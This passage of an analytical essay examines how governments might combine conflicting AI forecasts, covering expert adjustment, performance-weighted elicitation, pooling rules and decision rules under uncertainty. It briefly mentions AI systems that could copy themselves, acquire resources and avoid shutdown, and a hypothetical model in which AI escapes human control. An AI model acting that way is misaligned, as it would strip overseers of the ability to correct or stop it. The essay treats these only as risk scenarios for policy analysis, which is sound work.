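Short-range forecasts of AI test scores could meet the first condition now, and a hub could check their accuracy within months. Experience with COVID-19 forecasts suggests that their average would do well while the trend continued but fail when progress sped up or stalled, when planners would most need it. A good record on test scores would also be weak evidence that forecasts of AGI or serious harm are accurate, because those outcomes depend on further steps that the scores don't measure.

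Forecasts of AGI currently meet none of the three conditions, and forecasters can meet only the first by themselves. One way is to follow the IPCC's treatment of warming levels. Threat modellers who disagree about dates could all describe what would follow once AI systems can do a specified task, such as running a research project for a month without help. Their answers would then be comparable even if one expected such systems in 2027 and another in 2045. Choosing among the answers would still be harder than in climate science, where the models share physical laws that still hold in a warmer world. AI forecasters have scaling laws for a model's error, but no agreed theory of what a model with a given error can do.

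## What does expert judgement add to a set of models?

Experts can do three jobs alongside a set of models. They can adjust a model's output, as the Bank of England's committee did when it raised its wage forecasts. They can decide how much weight to give each rival model or forecaster. Where no model exists, as is usual for severe AI harm, they can estimate the numbers themselves. Researchers have mostly tested each job in a different field, so success at one is weak evidence that experts will succeed at the others.

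### Adjusting a model's output

The largest body of evidence on expert adjustments to model forecasts comes from businesses, which forecast the sales of thousands of products and soon learn how many they sold. In many companies, software extrapolates past sales, and a planner then changes the figure to account for factors missing from the software's data, such as an upcoming price promotion.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Planners' changes to the forecasts improved average accuracy at three of the companies. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A planner who doubles a forecast probably knows about a big order, whereas one who adds 3 percent may only be reacting to noise. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones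 and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales.

Planners also differ greatly in how often they adjust forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that planners at a food manufacturer changed 91 percent of their forecasts, while those at a retailer changed about 8 percent. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis of around 147,000 forecasts, found that adjustments typically reduced bias and error for just over half of the products. So a planner's change is worth having when it brings in a specific fact, but is otherwise little better than chance.

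People who adjust a forecast can also confuse it with a plan. A shop that wants a 98.5 percent chance of not running out of a product should order more than it expects to sell, but its sales forecast should stay the same. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which forecasters raised their sales forecasts when the in-stock target was higher, even though the researchers had told them to give the most likely value and paid them for accuracy. In their own experiment with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, the tendency was stronger during promotions.

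An AI forecaster who thinks preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early may give an earlier date for AGI without noticing why. If the government then adds its own safety margin, it counts the same concern twice. An office that records the model's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the reason for each change can at least find out later which kinds of change improved the forecasts.

### Weighting experts by a test

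When several experts forecast the same quantity, organisers usually weight them equally or by reputation. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative called the *classical model*, which weights experts by their performance on a test. Each expert answers questions from their own field without knowing the true answers, which the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert typically gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

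If the expert's percentiles are right, the true value will fall below the 5th percentile on 5 percent of questions, between the 5th and 50th on 45 percent, between the 50th and 95th on 45 percent, and above the 95th on 5 percent. Write pᵢ for these four expected shares and sᵢ for the shares that actually occur over N questions. The mismatch is

D = 2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that someone with perfect percentiles would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. It is calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's four counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.83. The second's are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half of the correct answers fell outside the expert's 90 percent ranges, and the statistical accuracy is about 0.014.

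The method also scores *informativeness*, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights each expert by the product of the two scores. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles informativeness, so if the second expert's ranges were half as wide as the first expert's, the second would still get only about one thirtieth of the first expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

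Ten questions are enough to detect differences in accuracy among experts on these panels because the differences are typically so large. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cites a comparison across 33 studies in which the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018). Economic forecasters are often about equally good, so estimated weights for their forecasts can need decades of data to beat equal weights.

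The quantities these panels are asked about rarely become known, so researchers check the method on the test questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80 percent of the questions, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the product of the two scores in 26 of the 33 studies. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting did better in 42 of them.

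However, the advantage of performance weighting was in narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A planner who mainly needs to know how bad things could get might therefore prefer equal weights.

Cooke co-wrote both evaluations of his own method, and they score it by the criteria it was designed to satisfy. Early tests by others gave mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found performance weighting ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for that question.

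Some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty. Stronger evidence for this comes from a different test, in which Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each panel, so that each artificial expert had a mixture of several people's answers. If differences in score were only luck, the shuffled panels would have varied about as much between experts as the real ones. They varied far less, and the odds against this happening by chance were at least a million to one.

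Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. One test question asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the correct answer was 200. Averaging their whole distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging medians typically gave 1.46 times the error of averaging distributions equally, and 1.65 times the error of averaging them with performance weights, so most of the improvement needed no weights. The comparison also seems to have scored the weights on the same questions used to set them, which would overstate their benefit.

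AI governance offices could write such test questions now, for example about the scores of next quarter's models or the number of reported incidents. Nobody has shown that experts who do well on these are also better at judging whether people would lose control of an AI system in the 2030s. The test would be most useful for finding experts whose ranges are much too narrow even for the next quarter.

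### Earthquake models on a logic tree

Nuclear regulators have to weigh rival earthquake models with very few outcomes to test them against, because the earthquakes that matter for a reactor may occur less than once in ten thousand years. Engineers arrange the models in a *logic tree*, where the branches at each fork are alternative answers to one question, such as how often a fault produces large earthquakes or how quickly shaking weakens with distance. Experts give each branch a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to one. Each path through the tree is a complete model of the hazard, and its weight is the product of its branches' weights.

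Suppose a tree has two models of how often earthquakes occur, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and two models of ground shaking, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The figures are invented.

| Earthquake rate | Shaking | Weight of the path | Yearly chance of damaging shaking, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 0.42 | 1 |
| Low | Strong | 0.18 | 5 |
| High | Weak | 0.28 | 4 |
| High | Strong | 0.12 | 40 |

The weighted mean is 7.2 in 100,000, and the median is 4. Paths with 88 percent of the weight give 5 or less, so the mean is higher than the estimates from most of the models on the tree. The one remaining path, with 12 percent of the weight, contributes two thirds of the mean. If the experts halved that weight, strengthening the reactor might no longer be justified.

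In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance builds on a procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee proposed in 1997. Specialists present and defend their own models at workshops. A team of evaluators then assigns weights to the models, which should represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations rather than the evaluators' own preferences. Independent reviewers observe the process. This makes the weights easier to check, but it can't show that they are right.

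Seismologists disagree about what the weights mean. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in 2005 that the weights are ratings of the models' relative merit, not probabilities, so regulators should choose a percentile of the results instead of the mean. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean in reply. If the weights are degrees of belief, the mean is the probability of damage they imply, and decision-makers need that figure to compare expected costs.

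The weights are strictly probabilities only if exactly one branch at each fork is true. Models of ground shaking don't meet this condition because they are all approximations, and several may be nearly equivalent because they share much of their data. One compromise is to treat each weight as the probability that its model is the best one on the tree. The weights can then sensibly sum to one, but the mean still excludes any possibility missing from the tree. Physics and geological records limit how much an earthquake tree can miss. A tree of AI threat models has no such limits, so its weighted mean could be badly wrong even if the experts ranked every branch correctly.

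### Supplying the estimates

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily qualify their views. The foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs, but simple statistical extrapolation was more accurate than either. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where they knew enough to build a convincing case for almost any prediction.

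A fox combines several models informally, so this result supports using more than one. But Tetlock observed how people already thought and didn't test whether hedgehogs improved when they used more models. Foxes may be more accurate for other reasons, such as caution.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project came closer to an experiment. It competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues group the project's methods into finding better forecasters, training and organising them well, improving the statistics, and letting people express finer degrees of uncertainty. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. Those figures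 combine the effects of all the methods.

The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. It also made the pooled probability more extreme. If p is the average forecast, the adjusted one is

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where a is greater than 1. Suppose three people each start at 50 percent, each finds a different and independent piece of evidence, and each ends at 70 percent. The odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 343 to 27, so someone with all three pieces of evidence should be at 93 percent. The average is still 70. Setting a to 3 corrects this exactly. If all three had read the same article, 70 percent would already be right, and the same correction would make the forecast badly overconfident. The right value of a depends on how much information the forecasters share, so the project estimated it from past questions.

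Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared the project's surveys with its *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The plain average of the survey forecasts was less accurate than the markets, but the average with all three adjustments was more accurate.

The choice of forecasters can matter more than the method of pooling their answers. The standard measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares members of the public with *superforecasters*, people identified in forecasting tournaments as unusually accurate, on a set of 498 questions. Taking the median of the public's answers instead of the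 mean improved the score from 0.159 to 0.145. Using superforecasters improved it to 0.111, although they gave only about eight answers per question, compared with about 49 from the public.

### Structured methods in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have put more effort into structuring how each analyst thinks than into pooling what analysts conclude. One of their standard techniques is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

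In a randomised experiment with fifty British intelligence analysts, half were trained in the technique and used it, while the others worked as they liked. All of them judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, assuming the twelve facts were independent.

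Analysts who used the technique missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21, a difference that could have been due to chance. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with the technique and 154 percent without it. The technique helped analysts recognise which facts were most useful, but it didn't help them turn those facts into better probabilities.

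Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more. The researchers first made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100 percent with the smallest possible changes. For example, 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent add up to 140, so each falls by 10 points. This correction reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging all fifty analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 9, and averaging just two or three analysts' answers achieved most of that further gain.

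Some of the gain came from the scoring. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle and the correct probabilities were fairly close to the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random answers didn't. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, found that neither analysis of competing hypotheses nor a method that used Bayes' theorem made individual judgements more accurate.

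### Months of argument about AI risk

Pooling treats experts' disagreements as errors that might cancel, but people might also come to agree if they heard one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute had offered rewards for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

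In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up focused on AI, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other.

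The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups were closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and how quickly societies would respond.

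Arguments between opponents sometimes have more effect than this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scientists who had run joint studies with their opponents, about 34 percent said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said there had been no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. But the AI forecasters could mostly only argue, whereas these scientists could test their disagreement by running an experiment together.

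A government that runs such a panel should expect to learn why its members disagree, but should not expect them to agree on a number. The superforecasters have better records, though mostly on events within a year or so, and the AI experts know more about the technology. Neither advantage is enough to decide whose forecast for 2100 deserves more weight.

### Risk models built from experts' estimates

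Experts may find it easier to estimate the parts of a threat model than the overall chance of catastrophe. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked experts for such estimates about cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report linked to the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI. They built nine models that each divide a type of attack into steps. Given an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking skill, experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The experts used a *Delphi* procedure, in which panel members give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their estimates. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the estimates and combined them into a distribution of harm.

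A planner can see which step affects the result most, replace an estimate when data arrive, and test what a safeguard at one step would achieve. Two experts who disagree about the total may find that they disagree about only one step. But because the model multiplies the estimates, their errors multiply too. If experts overestimate each of five factors by 20 percent, the model overestimates the harm by a factor of about 2.5. Nobody has yet compared the models' results with a long enough record of attacks to know how accurate the models are.

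Experts' estimates can also look more precise than the knowledge behind them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three more might. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between one in six and four in six. If an expert has to give a single number, readers can't see that range.

The report argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, and recommends methods that give a lower figure, called belief, and an upper figure, called plausibility. In the earlier example of the incident unit, starting now was the better plan if the chance of an early incident exceeded about 28 percent. A single estimate of 40 percent would appear to justify starting now, but a range of 17 to 67 percent includes the 28 percent threshold, so the decision would still depend on what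 the planner doesn't know. A wide range often won't pick out a plan, and the planner then needs some other rule for choosing.

### Can language models replace the panel?

Expert panels are slow and expensive, whereas a language model can answer the same question a hundred times in an afternoon. The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several copies of a language model that search the news independently and each give a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements between these forecasts and runs further searches to resolve them. The system then moves the resulting probability further from 50 percent, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it.

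Alur and colleagues built the system and tested it on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, and on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The table shows Brier scores.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | Prediction markets, 1,610 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Public, median | 0.145 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.111 | – |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.126 |
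| Market price | – | 0.111 |

The system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters but performed worse than the market price. Combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone, so its errors must have differed from the market's to some extent. The 1,610 questions are 322 questions at five dates each, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would be.

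The researchers also found that a plain average of the separate runs was hard to beat. When they had a language model read all the forecasts and judge which deserved more weight, its forecasts were substantially less accurate than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The model helped only when it could search for new facts. Planners in the business studies likewise did best when they had information that the software lacked.

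Testing such a system on past events is difficult because its searches can turn up articles written after the event. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results leaked information. They also ran a smaller live test, in which leaks were impossible, and the system was competitive with market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute was more cautious in October 2025. Superforecasters still led the best language model on its ForecastBench leaderboard, scoring 0.081 to the model's 0.101 (lower is better), and the institute extrapolated that models would catch up in late 2026.

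Averaging the answers of different language models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A hundred runs of one model have even more in common, including any bias the model learned in training.

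A panel of language models is probably already a reasonable substitute for a human panel on short-term questions with clear answers, and it can update its forecasts every day. But language models have no track record on severe AI harm either, and they learned about the subject from the same published arguments that divided the Forecasting Research Institute's participants. The companies that train them also influence how they answer questions about the dangers of AI, so a government that relied on them would get its risk estimates partly from the industry it oversees.

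## Can models that contradict each other be averaged?

Suppose one model gives a 1 percent chance that AI systems will be able to do AI research by themselves before 2030, and another gives a 60 percent chance. The first model assumes that scaling current methods will soon stop working, and the second assumes that it won't, so at most one of them is right. A planner can average the two probabilities but not the two assumptions, because "scaling will half work" is a third assumption that neither model makes. There is also more than one way to average the probabilities, and the choice can change the plan.

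### What each pooling rule assumes

With equal weights, the linear pool of 1 percent and 60 percent is 30.5 percent, and the logarithmic pool is about 11 percent. For a yes-or-no question, an equally weighted logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1 to 99 and 60 to 40, or 0.0101 and 1.5. The square root of their product is 0.123, which corresponds to a probability of 0.123/1.123, or about 11 percent.

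The linear pool follows from the rules of probability if exactly one of the models is right. If w is the chance that the first model is right, then

P(fast) = w × 0.01 + (1 − w) × 0.60

and a w of 0.5 gives 30.5 percent. This suits incompatible models but, as with the earthquake logic tree, it leaves out any possibility that is not on the list.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. It makes most sense when the forecasters have seen mostly the same evidence and each has somewhat misjudged its strength. It also gives the same result whether the planner pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose a new result had an 80 percent chance of appearing if progress will be fast and a 20 percent chance if it won't, so seeing it multiplies everyone's odds of fast progress by four. The logarithmic pool rises to 33 percent in either order. The linear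 pool gives 64 percent if the planner pools first, but 45 percent if the planner updates first and then averages with equal weights.

That mismatch disappears if the planner updates the weights too. The second model gave the new result a higher probability than the first did, so its weight rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the linear pool is 64 percent either way. Anyone who uses a linear pool for incompatible models should therefore revise the weights as evidence arrives, as Bayesian model averaging does.

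Whether the linear or the logarithmic pool better summarises the forecasts depends on how one measures the distance between them. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the linear pool is closest to its members, on average, under a broad family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that then happens, the answer depends on which forecast is assumed to be right. The logarithmic pool minimises the members' expected extra penalty if the pooled forecast is right, while the linear pool minimises the pooled forecast's expected extra penalty if one of the members is right. The second assumption better fits a planner with incompatible models.

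Krüger also shows that a linear pool of *calibrated* forecasts is underconfident, by an amount that depends on how much the forecasts differ. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Good Judgment Project moved its averages closer to 0 or 100 percent for a similar reason. That correction is hard to justify for AGI forecasts, because nobody can check whether the models are calibrated.

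The pools differ even more for dates. Suppose two models forecast the arrival of AGI with normal distributions, one centred on 2029 and the other on 2045, each with a standard deviation of two years. Their logarithmic pool is centred on 2037, with the same standard deviation. It gives a 38 percent chance that AGI will arrive within a year of 2037, although that chance is about 0.02 percent under each model. The linear pool keeps half the probability around 2029 and half around 2045. But its mean is also 2037, so a planner who looks only at the mean will still prepare for a date that is very unlikely under both models.

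### When a model says zero, or every model is wrong

As with the inflation forecasts earlier, a zero from the first model would make the logarithmic pool zero, while the linear pool would still be 30 percent. The logarithmic pool is also very sensitive to small probabilities. Lowering the first model's forecast from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the logarithmic pool from 11 to 3.7 percent, but barely changes the linear pool. The larger cut in the logarithmic pool is reasonable if the forecaster can tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand, but not if both numbers just mean "very unlikely".

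In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the sceptics put AI risk at 0.12 percent and the concerned group put it at 20 percent. Combining these forecasts gives 10 percent with a linear pool and 1.7 percent with a logarithmic pool.

The linear pool has the opposite weakness, since one high forecast can dominate it, as on the earthquake tree. If nine models give a chance of 0.1 percent and the tenth model gives 60 percent, the linear pool is 6 percent and the logarithmic pool is 0.2 percent. The tenth model may be the only one that includes an important mechanism, or it may be bad, and the planner can't tell which from either pool.

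If every forecast is too low, both pools are too low, but a planner can reserve some weight for a model that nobody has thought of. With 45 percent of the weight on each of the two original models and 10 percent in reserve, the linear pool lies between about 27 and 37 percent, depending on the missing model's forecast. Reserving weight doesn't give the logarithmic pool a useful lower limit, because a forecast of zero from the missing model would reduce the whole pool to zero.

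### A worked decision

Suppose a government has to choose a policy before it knows how fast AI will progress. The costs below are invented and include both the damage from AI and the burden of the policy. Strict limits might mean licences for large models or a pause in advanced AI development, which US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Response capacity means the incident unit from the earlier example, plus early warning and better defences. A committee might choose half-strength limits if it averaged a fast future and a slow one and planned for the result.

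| Plan | Cost if progress is fast | Cost if progress is slow | Expected cost at a 30% chance of fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 10 | 40 | 31 | 40 |
| No action | 100 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Response capacity | 30 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Half-strength limits | 60 | 20 | 32 | 50 |

Each plan's expected cost is the sum of its two possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. For response capacity, this is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16.

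Half-strength limits, the plan for the averaged future, have the highest expected cost. They are the worst of the four plans only when the chance of fast progress is between about 29 and 33 percent, but they are not the best at any probability. They halve the burden of strict limits if progress is slow, but leave most of the damage if it is fast. They would do better if the first half of the limits prevented most of the damage. If they cost 25 instead of 60 in the fast future, for example, their expected cost would be 21.5, less than that of strict limits or no action. The planner therefore has to work out what a moderate plan would do in each future, instead of assuming that it is safe.

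A planner certain of fast progress would choose strict limits, and one certain of slow progress would take no action. Neither would choose response capacity, but it has the lowest expected cost when the chance of fast progress is between 12.5 and 60 percent. If p is that chance, the expected cost is 10 + 20p for response capacity, 100p for no action, and 40 − 30p for strict limits.

The linear pool of the opening example, 30.5 percent, falls within that range, but the logarithmic pool, 11 percent, falls just below it, where doing nothing costs least. If 11 percent is the right probability, building response capacity costs only 1.2 more than doing nothing, but if 30.5 percent is right, doing nothing costs 14.4 more than building the capacity. A planner who can't decide between the pools should therefore build it.

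Without response capacity as an option, combining the models would gain almost nothing at a 30 percent chance of fast progress. The planner would do nothing, at an expected cost of 30, which is the same as for someone who followed the slow model alone and 1 less than for someone who followed the fast model alone. Combining helps more when the evidence clearly favours one model and the planner would otherwise have followed the other. At a 10 percent chance, for instance, it would reduce the expected cost by 27 for someone who would have followed the fast model. But at 30 percent, nearly all the benefit comes from response capacity, which a planner would probably look for only after taking both futures seriously.

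A government that knew the future would face a cost of 10 if progress were fast and 0 if it were slow, for an expected cost of 3. The expected planning error of response capacity is therefore 16 − 3 = 13, which is also the most the government should spend to learn in time which future it faces. It may be able to get some of this benefit from *triggers*, observable events agreed in advance that change the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when they do more than half of AI research. If such a trigger let the government tighten limits early enough to reduce the cost of a fast future from 30 to 20, the expected cost of the response plan would fall from 16 to 13.

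### Three rules for choosing

One rule is to minimise expected cost. Another is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the planning error in each future. Strict limits have a regret of 0 if progress is fast and 40 if it is slow, so their largest regret is 40. A third rule is to look for a *robust plan*, one that does acceptably under every model considered, even if it is best under none. Here "acceptable" could mean a cost of at most 35 in either future.

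| Rule | Choice with response capacity on the list | Choice without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, at 30% | Response capacity | No action |
| Smallest largest regret | Response capacity | Strict limits |
| Cost of 35 or less in both futures | Response capacity | No plan qualifies |

The rules agree when there is a plan that is cheap in both futures. When there isn't, the choice of rule decides the policy.

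Minimising expected loss requires a probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI risk doesn't have a usable one. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from a precise model of the game. AI risk has neither comparable past events nor a precise model, so forecasts are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. A policy's effects are uncertain too, and sometimes it isn't clear whether the policy would raise or lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and nobody knows how heavily to weigh a breach of that principle.

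*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between speculative AI risks and the risk of nuclear war is not so sharp, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 percent or more.

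A decision also depends on a probability even when nobody states it. In the invented example, doing nothing minimises expected cost only if the chance of fast progress is below 12.5 percent, so a government that chooses to do nothing for that reason is implicitly assuming the chance is that low. It doesn't need an exact figure, though, because response capacity has the lowest expected cost at any chance between 12.5 and 60 percent.

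A more serious problem is that one enormous loss can outweigh everything else. If taking no action led to a loss of 10,000 in the fast future instead of 100, response capacity would be the better choice whenever the chance of that future was above 0.1 percent. The decision would then depend mainly on how large a catastrophe someone had entered in the table.

Minimising the largest regret needs no probabilities, but the result depends on which models the planner includes. Suppose someone adds a third model in which AI escapes human control and only limits set beforehand help much. Under this model, the loss is 20 with strict limits, 70 with half-strength limits, 110 with response capacity and 120 with no action. The largest regret of response capacity rises from 20 to 90, while that of strict limits stays at 40, so a planner using this rule would now choose strict limits, even if the new model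 had a one in a million chance of being right. A planner who minimised expected loss and gave the new model 1 percent of the weight would still choose response capacity, with an expected loss of about 17 against 31 for strict limits.

Adding a new plan can also change which of the existing plans the regret rule picks, even if the rule doesn't pick the new one. Suppose the only options are strict limits and no action, with largest regrets of 40 and 90. The rule picks strict limits. Then a minister proposes an AI subsidy that would cost 115 if progress is fast but bring a net gain of 60 if it is slow. The largest regrets are now 100 for strict limits, 90 for no action and 105 for the subsidy, so the rule picks no action.

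Looking for a robust plan requires neither probabilities nor comparisons with the best plan, but someone has to decide what cost is acceptable. Strict limits would also qualify if the threshold were 45 instead of 35, and no plan would qualify if it were 25. The rule also ignores how likely each future is. At a 5 percent chance of fast progress, the expected cost is 11 for response capacity, the robust plan, and 5 for no action, so the robust plan's expected cost is more than twice as high. Anyone who can add a pessimistic enough model to the list can also disqualify any plan.

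So all three rules depend on judgement. Someone must choose the probabilities for the first, the models and plans for the second, and the models and the limit for the third. Since the choice of models can decide the result, a government should record who included each model and why, and test whether the plan changes when any one of them is removed.

### The case for relying on one model

One argument for using a single model is coherence. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view and AI 2027 are each coherent accounts of how technology affects society, and that mixing them risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They accept that keeping to one view makes them more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A government that took its licensing rules from one view and its open-source subsidies from the other might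 pay for two policies that undermine each other.

But some mixtures are consistent. According to the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the economy are largely separate from their arguments about safety, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) does roughly this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but thinks the government may be justified in keeping some products off the market because AI's dangers are unpredictable.

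A single model also makes it easier to hold people accountable. If a ministry plans for slow progress and progress turns out to be fast, everyone can see which assumption failed and who chose it. A pooled forecast that gives fast progress a 30 percent chance is compatible with either outcome, so the people who set its weights can defend them whatever happens. The ministry could reduce this problem by publishing each model's forecast and weight, but responsibility for the result would still be harder to assign than with a single model.

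Using one model is also faster. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub needed about five weeks to publish each set of projections, even with models already built. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late under the shortest credible timelines. A government that believed those timelines might reasonably act on one model now instead of spending a year assembling six.

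Finally, both pools score worse than whichever model turns out to be better. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if fast progress happens, while the linear pool scores 0.48 and the logarithmic pool 0.79. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001, the linear pool 0.09 and the logarithmic pool 0.01. A planner who knew which model was better should therefore use it alone.

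It is hard to know which one that is. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. They add that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results.

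Even a good record may not carry over from one question to another. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published an essay about what AI would look like in 2026. According to AI as Normal Technology, his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later acknowledged. This is limited evidence, since it is his opponents' account of one essay, but it suggests that a planner might trust one model on capability and another on diffusion, provided the two parts are compatible.

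A compromise is to base the plan on one model and test it against the others, much as the Bank of England built its forecasts around one model, COMPASS, and used the others in its suite to correct it. The plan then has one set of assumptions and someone responsible for them. The planner can use the other models to find where the plan would fail badly, without averaging them with the first.

### When a defence against one risk worsens another

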